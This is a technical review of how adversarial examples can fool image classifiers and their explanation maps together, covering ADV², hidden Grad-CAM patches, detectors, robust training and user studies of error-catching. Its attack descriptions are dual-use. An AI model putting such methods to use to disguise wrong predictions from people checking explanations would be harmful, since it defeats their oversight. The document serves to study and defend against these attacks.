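The most practical test used photographs of skin lesions. The classifier, a winning entry in a 2018 competition, sorts lesions into seven diagnoses with 82.27% accuracy. After ADV² changed the diagnosis, the new explanation map's overlap with the original still exceeded 0.62 for every explainer. A doctor checking the map would therefore still see the classifier apparently relying on the lesion.

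Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, ask when such attacks matter if a person sees the picture, the predicted class and the explanation. If software labels a photograph of a dog "fire engine", a plausible explanation does not help the attacker much, because anyone can see the mistake. It can help more on hard tasks, where the person may also be wrong. Vadillo and colleagues describe a doctor who misdiagnoses a scan that the model would have classified correctly. An attacker can make the model agree with the doctor, and a convincing explanation makes the wrong diagnosis more persuasive.

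### Why the two can be moved separately

Zhang and colleagues propose that an explainer captures only part of what the classifier does, which they call the prediction-interpretation gap. The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to one image. A masking method does not use the network's internal layers, and CAM does not measure how the prediction responds to changes in the input. A trained explainer relies on patterns it learned from its training data. To keep a map unchanged, an attacker has to preserve only the aspect of the classifier's behaviour that the map depends on.

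Two experiments tested ADV² with target maps unrelated to the picture. In the first, the target map was a rectangle or circle at a random position, and the classifier still predicted the attacker's chosen class for 99 to 100% of images. With map values between 0 and 1, the new CAM maps differed from the target by an average of 0.04 per pixel and from the original map by 0.50. For gradient maps, the differences were 0.10 and 0.16, a much weaker result. In the second experiment, the attack made the classifier assign the picture to one class while the explainer produced a map taken from a picture of a different class. The classifier predicted the chosen class every time.

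Misleading both the classifier and the explanation with one perturbation is easier than it sounds, because an explanation can impose few conditions on the perturbation. For a 224×224 picture, ResNet-50's last convolutional layer is a 7×7 grid, so a CAM map consists of 49 numbers stretched to the size of the picture. Fixing those numbers imposes 49 conditions on a perturbation with 150,528 adjustable values. A gradient map has at least one entry for each of the 50,176 pixels, so fixing it leaves far less freedom. This count ignores the perturbation budget and the network's nonlinearity, but it is consistent with the finding that gradient maps were the hardest to preserve.

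For integrated gradients, Zhang and colleagues prove that the two aims do conflict. This method's scores always add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for a reference picture. If the original $x_\circ$ serves as the reference for the attacked picture $x_*$, and $\Delta m_i$ is the resulting score of input $i$, then

$$f(x_*) - f(x_\circ) = \sum_i \Delta m_i \le \sum_i |\Delta m_i|$$

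The attacker wants the left side to be large, which forces the right side, a stand-in for the total change in the map, to be at least as large. But the total can be large even if each value in the map changes very little. A rise of 0.9 in the probability of the wrong class, spread evenly over 150,528 values, is about 0.000006 per value. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too loose to stop an attack.

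A natural response is to build models that explain themselves, with the prediction and the explanation trained together. Vadillo and colleagues consider it an open question whether the gap between the two exists in such models. They also cite attacks on one kind, which compares pictures with typical examples of each class. These attacks changed the explanation but not the predicted class, so joint training alone does not ensure that the two change together.

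### Patches that the map does not highlight

When an attack alters every pixel a little, it is hard to say what a correct map should highlight. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, avoided this problem by using adversarial patches. The attacker can change only the pixels inside the patch, so the cause of the wrong answer must be there, and a reliable map for the wrong class should highlight the patch.

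Grad-CAM highlights ordinary patches strongly. Subramanya and colleagues then made patches that were also meant to keep Grad-CAM's scores low inside the patch. Their square patches covered 8.2% of the picture and sat in a corner, away from the main object. A completely even map would therefore put 8.2% of its total score inside the patch.

| Network | Share of map inside an ordinary patch | Inside a hidden patch | Chosen class reached, ordinary | Chosen class reached, hidden |
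| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 76.26% | 6.80% | 99.98% | 77.88% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 100% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 93.6% |

The VGG19 results cover all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and the others 5,000 each. Hiding the patch made the attacks less likely to produce the chosen class, most clearly on VGG19, where more than a fifth missed it. This drawback disappeared when the attacker needed only some wrong answer. The classifier then kept its original answer for only 0.05% of images, and the share inside the patch fell to 2.61%.

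The attack also worked on a network whose developers had used object outlines to train it to produce better Grad-CAM maps. Hidden patches made the network predict the chosen class in 94.70% of attempts, slightly more often than ordinary patches, and accounted for 3.2% of the map.

Grad-CAM shows what supports a class in the picture as it stands, so its map could be accurate and still miss a patch that works by changing how the network responds to the rest of the scene. A better test is to cover parts of the picture in turn and watch the score, because covering the patch removes the attack. On the specially trained network, these occlusion maps put 80.44% of their total inside ordinary patches and 31.59% inside patches that the researchers had hidden only from Grad-CAM. Subramanya and colleagues count this as a success for the attack, but it is a partial one, since 31.59% is still nearly four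 times the patch's share of the area and a careful reader of the map might notice.

These patches were tailored to individual pictures. The researchers also made one patch for each of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection of photographs, and tested them on new pictures. No patch contained more than 3.7% of the Grad-CAM map. The "cow" patch made the classifier predict the chosen class 34.3% of the time, and every other patch did so at least 84% of the time. Grad-CAM had also missed some ordinary patches that weren't designed to evade it. The ordinary "bus" patch contained none of the map, and the "potted plant" patch contained 1.1%.

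Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, did the same with faint perturbations that cover the whole picture. They trained a network to generate a single perturbation for all pictures that changes most predictions and disturbs the maps as little as possible. One of their three datasets contains 5,863 chest X-rays of children, labelled "pneumonia" or "normal". On DenseNet-121, the joint perturbations changed 76 to 84% of the X-ray predictions, compared with 75 and 79% for two ordinary universal attacks. Overlap with the original Grad-CAM maps was 0.54, compared with 0.44 and 0.47 for the ordinary attacks. For a trained explainer, it was as much as 0.85, compared with 0.72 and 0.71. These gains are smaller than those of ADV², probably because the same perturbation has to preserve a different map for every picture.

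### How much ordinary attacks disturb maps

Hiding an attack is only necessary if an ordinary one would be visible in the explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that PGD examples were easy to identify by their maps, but Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, seem to have found the opposite. They attacked EfficientNetV2B0, a compact ImageNet classifier, with FGSM and an iterated version of it. Accuracy fell from 89.94% to 58.73% with FGSM and 45.50% with the iterated version, while their measures of the explanations hardly changed. For Grad-CAM, the overlap fell from 34.66% to 33.67% and 32.75%, respectively. For SmoothGrad and for LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image, it changed by less than half a percentage point.

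The studies measured different things, as a comparison with two others makes clear:

| Study | Explainer | Reference | Similarity after an ordinary attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | masking, trained | original map | 0.21, 0.29 |
| Ning and colleagues | Grad-CAM | original map | 0.55 to 0.57 |
| Subramanya and colleagues | Grad-CAM | original map | 0.77 |
| Nur and Sadat | Grad-CAM | outline of the object | 0.33 to 0.34, from 0.35 |

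The last row differs from the others because Nur and Sadat never compared the new map with the old one. They compared the top 15% of pixels in each map with an outline of the object drawn by a segmentation program. Suppose a bird fills 30% of a picture, and the top 15% of pixels all lie on its front half. The overlap with the outline is 0.5. If an attack moves the whole highlighted area to the back half, the overlap is still 0.5, although the two highlighted areas share no pixels.

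The attacks also had different goals. Zhang and colleagues targeted a random class, so their attack might have to make the classifier label a bird as a fire engine. Nur and Sadat accepted any wrong class, which for a bird may well be another kind of bird, recognised from the same part of the picture. Their averages also include images that the classifier still got right, but this alone can't explain why Grad-CAM's overlap fell so little. The stronger attack made the classifier newly misclassify 84 of the 189 images, and even if those images accounted for the entire fall in overlap, their own average would have fallen by only about four points.

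The choice of explainer and measure accounts for some of the remaining spread. The ordinary attacks in Ning and colleagues' experiment already leave Grad-CAM maps that count as plausible under Zhang and colleagues' rule. Overlap also depends on how much of the picture counts as highlighted. Two random maps overlap by 0.33 on average if each highlights half the picture, and by 0.08 if each highlights 15%. Subramanya and colleagues' 0.77 comes from a different formula, and from maps for the original class instead of the wrong one. Using the original class favours similarity, because the object is still in the picture.

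Support for the view that ordinary attacks disturb explanations comes from outside image classification. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, study classifiers of signals such as electrocardiograms (ECGs). Under certain technical conditions, they prove that one ordinary attack step of size $\epsilon$ on a signal with $d$ values produces an explanation $A$ with

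$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|A\|_{1,\,\text{outside }\Omega}\big] \ge c\,\epsilon\,(d - |\Omega|)$$

where $\Omega$ is the short stretch of signal that a plausible explanation would highlight and $c$ is a positive constant. The total importance outside that stretch grows with the number of values there. The theorem also suggests how Nur and Sadat's measure could miss a real change. A thin layer of importance spread over the whole picture may add up to a great deal without altering which pixels rank in the top 15%.

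The two findings are compatible, because ordinary attacks change maps, often substantially, but the altered map may still fall on the object. Nur and Sadat conclude that their measures are poor at revealing attacks. This matters to an operator, who doesn't have the map of the unaltered picture for comparison. Checking whether the map falls on the object is one of the few tests available, and in their experiment images altered by ordinary attacks passed it about as well as unaltered images did. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether they notice more than these measures detect.

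### Detectors that read explanation maps

A program can learn what maps of unaltered pictures look like and flag maps that differ. Wang, Wu and colleagues built a detector, X-Ensemble, that trains one small network on each of four kinds of map (gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation) and a fifth on the picture itself. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, combines the networks' outputs. If the forest detects an attack, another component erases suspicious pixels and the classifier processes the picture again.

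The researchers chose a random forest partly because it has no gradient for an attacker to follow. Like the defences that masked their gradients, this choice stops only some attacks. The four kinds of map are also more similar than they look, because all of them work backwards from the class score to the pixels.

*PASA* (2024) describes a simpler detector that needs no examples of attacks. It adds noise to a picture, measures how much the prediction and the map change, and rejects the picture if those changes fall outside thresholds learned from unaltered pictures. On average it beat four earlier detectors by 14% on CIFAR-10, 4% on CIFAR-100 and 35% on ImageNet. It also remained competitive when an attacker targeted both the prediction and the map, an attack that took more computation than an ordinary one.

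Such results can be fragile, as a replication of Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) shows. AmI, which attracted attention in 2018, detects attacks on face recognition. It strengthens the units that respond to recognisable features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and raises an alarm if the classifier's answer changes. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) ran the original code on the original data. At the default setting, the detection rate was 0.19 for one patch attack, compared with the published 0.97, and 0.66 for FGSM, compared with 0.91. They could match the published figures only by choosing a separate setting for each attack, which an operator cannot do without knowing which attack to expect.

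The original test set contained only adversarial images, so it couldn't be used to measure false alarms. Ma and Ye's counts suggest that false alarms are a serious problem. When AmI was set to catch all three attacks it had missed by default, it also flagged 4,948 of 5,385 pictures (92%) on which the attack had failed and the recogniser was still right, compared with 10 of 4,251 at the default setting. Results also changed with the operating system and the software library, although this comparison is based on only a handful of pictures.

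Other defences use the explanation to remove an attack. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) covers the pixels behind the concepts that most influenced the prediction, on the assumption that a patch will be among them. It outperforms PatchCleanser on attacked and unaltered images and does not require the patch's size. But PatchCleanser has a robustness proof for patches up to a stated size, and *Concept-Based Masking* has not yet been tested against an attacker who targets its explanations. Subramanya and colleagues' patches are a reason to run that test, although they were designed for a different explainer.

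*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared many patch defences and found that detectors generally weaken against attackers who plan for them. However, *SpaNN* (2025), which looks for patches by applying a range of thresholds to a saliency map, found that patches made to evade it were also less effective as attacks. A detector that forces attackers to use weaker patches has some value even when they can evade it.

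### Several explainers, or one trained on attacks

If each explainer captures a different part of the classifier's behaviour, an attack on one should produce an unusual map from another. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making ADV² examples against each explainer and running the other three on them. The table entries show the average per-pixel difference between the new map and the original one for ResNet-50.

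| Explainer producing the map | PGD | Attack on gradient | Attack on CAM | Attack on masking | Attack on trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Masking | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Trained | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

The smallest figure in each row is for the attack made against that explainer. Attacks made against other explainers changed the map about as much as PGD did, with one exception. Examples that kept the masking map plausible changed the trained explainer's map far more, by 0.74.

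Zhang and colleagues conclude that running several dissimilar explainers is a promising defence. The table supports this, but attacks on CAM partly carried over to other explainers. Examples made against CAM disturbed the trained explainer's map about 40% less than PGD did, and the masking map about 35% less. The patches hidden from Grad-CAM also became less visible on occlusion maps. Explainers applied to the same classifier can fail together, so an assurance case should not count them as independent safeguards without evidence.

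Different explainers often disagree about unaltered pictures, so disagreement alone is not reliable evidence of an attack. An attacker can also include every explainer in the set in the attack's objective. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility but leave testing it to later work, so the low transfer in the table describes only attackers who did not know there was a second explainer.

They also propose training the explainer on ADV² examples, rewarding it when an attacked picture gets a different map from the original. They tried this with the trained explainer on ResNet-50. Afterwards, ADV² no longer kept the map plausible, while the maps for unaltered pictures stayed almost the same. The new explainer also reacted more strongly to random noise that made the classifier err.

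This defence deliberately makes maps less stable, so it would score worse on measures such as maximum sensitivity, which favour maps that stay the same under small changes. But if a small change flips the prediction, a map that stays the same fails to show that anything has changed. Wang, Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after attacking ECG classifiers, where they produced a chosen diagnosis together with an explanation resembling a chosen one. They call stable explanations a misleading proxy for robust decisions. Requirements for stable maps therefore need to be explicitly limited to cases where the prediction is correct and unchanged.

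### How much the attacker has to know

The experiments by Zhang, Subramanya, Ning and their colleagues, like the ECG attack, assume that the attacker can compute gradients through both the classifier and the explainer. This is realistic if the attacker is a dishonest insider, or if the product uses a public model and a standard explanation tool. It is a strong assumption if the maker keeps the classifier and explainer secret.

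Zhang and colleagues argue that secrecy offers limited protection, because an attacker who can query the classifier can train a substitute and derive a substitute explainer from it. They did not test this, but *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) later tested a similar attack, which combined examples made on other models with queries to the target. The attack fooled classifiers including ResNet and DenseNet at a high rate, and the CAM maps of attacked and unaltered pictures were hard to tell apart. CAM is an easier case for the attacker because its maps come directly from the classifier's last layers. A trained explainer has its own weights, which a substitute for the classifier would not reproduce.

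The joint attacks on images also targeted older convolutional networks, mostly VGG, ResNet and DenseNet designs from 2014 to 2017. The results do not show how often such attacks would succeed against the vision transformers and vision-language models that a supplier might offer now.

Keeping the type of explainer secret could help, because most ADV² examples transferred badly between types. But there are only a few common types, and an attacker can prepare for each. A supplier who relies on this secrecy should therefore also report what happens when the attacker guesses the type correctly.

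## Experiments on whether robust training yields better explanations

Developers use adversarial training to protect a model's predictions, but it also changes the model's explanation maps, which its training objective doesn't mention. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows loss gradients for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other visible features, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping extreme values.

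If robust training also improved explanations, an approver could get both robustness and better explanations by requiring it. But Tsipras and colleagues judged the explanation maps by eye and called their experiments "only exploratory". *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims about robust models matching human vision still rested mostly on visualisations.

### Measuring the resemblance

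Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the visual impression with a number. For an image $x$ and the gradient $g$ of the winning class score, they define the alignment as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle|}{\|g\|}$$

Alignment is large when the saliency map, treated as a vector, points in the same direction as the image or in the opposite direction. For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, alignment equals robustness, measured as the distance from the image to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently.

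To test this in deep networks, the researchers trained 16 digit classifiers and seven versions of ResNet-50 with different penalties on the length of the gradient, a simpler defence than adversarial training. Median alignment rose steadily with median robustness among the ImageNet models, and rose and then levelled off among the digit models. But within a single ImageNet model, alignment and robustness were not visibly correlated from image to image, so a clean map is not evidence that the prediction for that image is hard to change.

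Alignment also compares the map with the whole picture rather than just the object in it. A map that copied the picture would get the highest score and reveal nothing about the model. In images of digits, the black background pixels are zero, so importance assigned to them adds nothing to the inner product, even when the model relies on the absence of a stroke. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability.

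Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that gradients also match human perception under another defence, randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse by training networks to have such gradients, and the networks became more robust to attack. However, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that models trained to be excessively robust on small ImageNet pictures lost both accuracy and gradient alignment.

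### Why the speckle disappears

By the linear argument, an attacker with a budget of $\epsilon$ per pixel value raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Adversarial training therefore approximately minimises

$$L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

Every non-zero entry now adds a penalty, and it remains only if the network's use of that pixel reduces the ordinary loss by more than the penalty. Faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels incur a large penalty because their small entries add up. Training removes these patterns first and keeps strong contrasts, such as the outline of an animal. The map looks cleaner without the scattered small entries because people saw them as noise.

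A theoretical example from Tsipras and colleagues shows how robust training can change a classifier's gradient map. One input matches the label 95% of the time, and $d$ others are each only weakly related to it. An ordinary classifier is right more than 99% of the time by averaging the weak inputs, and its map is spread evenly over all $d$ of them. An attacker can reverse the weak inputs' relation to the label by changing each one slightly, so a robust classifier uses only the first input. Its map highlights that input alone, and its accuracy is 95%. Both maps are entirely faithful to their classifiers, but the second is easier to read because it describes a simpler and less accurate model.

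How the attacker's budget is measured also affects which gradients training favours. Gradients of $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ both have length 5, but their absolute values add up to 7 and 5. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget does equally well against both, while one with a per-pixel limit does better against $(3, 4)$. Training against the per-pixel attacker therefore favours $(5, 0)$, the sparser gradient.

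Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They study networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes. As the training set and the network grow, and the budget and the penalty on the weights shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier $f$ that is as accurate as the data allow. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

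$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, \mu(x)\, dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

where $\mu$ is the density of the data, $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures how large the weights must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of the weight penalty to the budget. The first term is the ℓ1 penalty from the informal argument, averaged over the data.

The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard method only for particular loss functions, and it does not cover deep networks. Experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet still showed the predicted pattern. Even small perturbation budgets, which hardly reduced accuracy, gave sparser gradients. One sparsity measure counts entries below a fixed threshold, so it would rise if the whole gradient shrank, but a second measure that ignores overall size showed the same trend. Training with an ℓ2 budget did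 not increase sparsity on the second measure, as the $(3, 4)$ example suggests.

A sparse map can still be of little use. Lunk and colleagues point out that their penalty favours gradients that are zero for many images and sparse only for those near the boundary between classes, so the map for an easily classified image could be blank.

### Smoothing inside the network

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* measures several properties on the same networks. Its proposed method adds a filter after the first block of layers that blurs the internal feature maps, and then trains the whole network adversarially. The comparison covers Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. It uses 1,000 test images per dataset that all three versions of the network classified correctly. The figures for plain gradient maps are:

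| Images and training | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Instability relative to output (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with smoothing | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
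| CIFAR-10, adversarial with smoothing | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial with smoothing | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

The faithfulness test removes the pixels that an explanation map ranks highest and measures how quickly accuracy falls. Adversarial training made the Fashion-MNIST maps much sparser without making them more faithful. With integrated gradients, faithfulness rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on Imagenette. Robust training therefore sometimes helps, but sparsity does not predict when it will. The test is also weak for comparing maps from different networks, because a network that is more sensitive to missing pixels will score well even if its map is no better.

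When the researchers added random noise to the images, maps from adversarially trained networks changed less than maps from ordinary networks, but they scored worse on the instability measure in the table. That measure divides the change in the map by the change in the network's output. Robust training makes the output steadier, so the ratio can rise even while the maps become more stable. An approver who reads that a map is "stable" needs to know whether the supplier measured the change in the map alone or relative to the change in the output.

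In the same study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 1 to 5. Their agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision averaged 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with smoothing. Their trust in the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the smoothed version easiest to understand. Some described the adversarially trained maps as sharper but incomplete.

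These ratings measure how convincing a map is, and participants put more trust in the networks that made about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was wrong 19.5% of the time and the ordinary one 9.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, the error rates were 20.1% and 10.1%.

### Training towards a chosen map

A developer can also specify what the network's maps should look like. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a ResNet-50 with a method called EGAT, which rewards the network for keeping its predictions and Grad-CAM maps the same under attack, and for producing maps that resemble a guide. Expert outlines are expensive, so the guide is normally a greyscale copy of the input picture.

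EGAT was tested on four photograph collections and on wildlife pictures from cameras at four locations. Accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.02, about 5/255, rose from 4% to 56% on one photograph collection and from 12% to 55% at one camera location. The explanations improved on one measure of faithfulness but got worse on another. Comprehensiveness, the fall in the class probability when the highlighted regions are removed, improved on seven of the eight datasets compared with ordinary training. Sufficiency is the fall when only those regions remain, so lower is better. It got worse on seven of the eight datasets, going from 15 to 52 at one camera location. The network depended on the highlighted regions but could not classify well from them alone, so the maps left out other evidence that it needed.

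Adding the guide to EGAT improved comprehensiveness on only four of the eight datasets and sufficiency on only two. This is unsurprising, since the guide is a greyscale copy of the image and would give a white wall more weight than a black dog in front of it. Guides labelled by people seem more promising. They raised accuracy on photographs from collections not used in training from 39.0% to 45.4% in one case and from 46.6% to 56.8% in another.

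When a supplier trains a network to match a chosen map, the map's appearance is no longer independent evidence of what the network uses to classify an image. Heo and colleagues used the same basic technique, adding a term for the map to the training objective, to make networks produce false maps while keeping their accuracy.

The studies measured different things under the heading of better explanations:

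| Study | Sparsity | Stability | Agreement with what people see | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tsipras and colleagues | no | no | by eye | no |
| Etmann and colleagues | no | no | similarity to the picture | no |
| Lunk and colleagues | yes | no | no | no |
| *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* | yes | random noise | ratings | removing pixels |
| EGAT | no | three examples | no | removing and keeping regions |

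Robust training produces cleaner gradients by changing the model, whereas the effect of guided backpropagation is cosmetic, since its maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. Robust training also removes the obstacle that Ilyas and colleagues identified, that no map can be both faithful and meaningful while the model relies on patterns people cannot see. But the model may still rely on the wrong visible pattern. For example, a classifier that identifies ships by the open water around them may withstand every perturbation of 8/255, because the water covers a large area and is high in contrast. A map that neatly outlined the ship would then be wrong about what the classifier uses. The benefit is also confined to the robust model, so a supplier cannot use its maps to explain a more accurate ordinary model.

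### Direct attacks on the maps

Random noise is a weak test of an explanation map. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead attacked maps directly, trying to make the map of one picture match that of another. They tested 22,350 ordered pairs from 150 CIFAR-10 images. Stronger adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0 to 35%, but the attack still removed 38% of the squared difference between the two maps in the most robust network, compared with 40% in the ordinary one. The difference left after the attack almost doubled, from 6.2 to 11.6 (in units of $10^{-7}$), mainly because the difference before the attack had also risen, from 10.4 to 18.6.

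Sparsity may account for the larger starting difference. If two maps each spread a total of 1 evenly over 100 pixels, with no pixels in common, their squared differences sum to 0.02. With 50 pixels each, the sum is 0.04. Sparse maps therefore start further apart, whether or not they are harder to manipulate.

The share of the difference that an attack removes is a fairer comparison. These shares follow from the published averages for gradient maps multiplied by the input:

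| Images | Small network, ordinary | Small network, adversarial | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 59% | 56% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39% | 34% | 61% | 32% |
| TinyImageNet | 34% | 29% | 53% | 25% |

Adversarial training roughly halved the attack's progress on ResNet-18. On the small network it made little difference, and on CIFAR-10 it made the attack more effective. Robust training can therefore make explanation maps harder to manipulate, but the effect depends on the network and has to be measured.

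Chen and colleagues also added a training term that made the maps either less or more sensitive to random noise. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 35% in both versions of the small network, while the difference left after an attack varied sixfold. They conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not strongly correlated. Oddly, the maps trained to react more to noise scored as more robust. These maps again started further from their targets, and the attack removed a similar share of the difference in both versions, 60% and 64%. The experiment supports the conclusion that robust accuracy cannot replace a test of the maps, but it also casts doubt on the final difference as a measure of their robustness.

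Evidence about one kind of map may not apply to another. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* compares adversarial training with methods that need less computation, including training with a larger learning rate, on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The larger learning rate made gradient maps more robust with little extra computation. Many users of transformers instead display attention, a set of weights, adding up to one, that the network assigns to patches of the image. If a layer can put nearly all its attention on a single patch, an attacker may be able to move it all to another. A larger learning rate tends to make such concentration possible, so the methods that made gradient maps more robust often failed to do the same for attention maps and sometimes made them less robust. Removing the requirement that the weights add up to one restored the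 benefit, but this changes the network's design.

When attacks exceed the training budget, there is more evidence about predictions than about maps. EGAT's accuracy on the wildlife pictures fell to between 10 and 20% under the larger PGD budgets tested, which went up to 0.04. Its published maps under attack cover three pictures, and the attacks targeted the prediction. At those larger budgets EGAT misclassified most of the wildlife pictures, so a map that stayed on the animal would usually make a wrong answer more convincing. Tsipras and colleagues used up to 50 times the training budget on their simplified ImageNet, and the altered pictures often looked to people like members of the new class. A good map of such a picture should highlight the new object.

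## Studies of people who use explanations to catch errors

An explanation map stops a wrong prediction only if somebody acts on it. People who propose maps as a safeguard assume four things:

1. The operator looks at the map before acting.
2. A wrong prediction comes with a recognisably wrong map.
3. The operator recognises that the map is wrong.
4. The operator then overrides the model.

The safeguard fails if any one of these four steps fails. If each step succeeded 80% of the time once the operator had reached it, the operator would stop only 41% of the model's errors.

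Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of explanation maps. Of these, 47 compared people who had maps with people who did not. The maps helped in 55% of the 47 studies, did harm in 30% and made no difference in 70%. The percentages overlap because many studies measured several outcomes.

Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias in the model, as a developer or an approver might. They helped less when people had to classify the image themselves, and then mostly when the model was right, so they are less useful to an operator who has to catch the model's errors.

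### Time to look at the map

In some systems, operators cannot use an explanation map to catch errors because there is no time to correct the output. Vadillo and colleagues give self-driving cars and mass content filtering as examples.

*AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) describes tests with operators who classified sonar images to find underwater mines, either unaided or with different levels of help from a classifier. Heat maps slowed the operators' responses without improving their classifications, though half of the operators still thought the maps had some use. A conference paper from the same work, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, adds that the tests also measured false alarms. Of the published tests, these seem the closest to military image analysis, but they did not involve an attack.

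### Anticipating a model's mistakes

The most encouraging result comes from *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021), which used unaltered photographs that a classifier confidently gets wrong but a person would not. Participants had to predict the classifier's answer by choosing between two classes. When the classifier was wrong, one of the two was the true class.

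The 160 participants formed four groups of 40, and the experiment had 89 trials. One group saw no explanation, one saw maps, one saw four example pictures chosen to convey the classifier's answer, and one saw both maps and examples. The published effects are in log-odds. For a typical participant, they correspond to these rates of correct prediction:

| Picture | No explanation | Maps | Examples | Both |
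| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naturally misleading, classifier wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Ordinary, classifier wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Ordinary, classifier right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

Without explanations, participants mostly assumed that the classifier would label a picture the way they would. With maps, they foresaw nearly twice the share of errors on misleading pictures, but still missed about half. They were also slightly more likely to predict an error where there was none. If a classifier got 50 of 1,000 pictures wrong, and all 50 were misleading, a person with maps would foresee about 24 of the errors instead of 13, but would also raise about 50 false alarms instead of 26.

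The task tests whether people understand the classifier, but not whether they would overrule it. Folke and colleagues call this understanding a prerequisite for oversight. They suggest that the maps helped by showing that the classifier was relying on strange parts of the picture. An attack that controls both the map and the prediction can remove that clue.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

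In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

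A map that people find convincing is therefore weak evidence that the prediction is correct. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, then at the rates for birds, it would be right on 90.7% of the predictions that participants believe.

In another task, participants saw maps for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird images, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

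*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague concepts on fine scales, and for changing how explanations based on typical image parts are presented. Neither objection applies to the four-way choice with Grad-CAM, which uses neither ratings nor such parts. A more serious limitation is that real operators, unlike the participants, can read the label.

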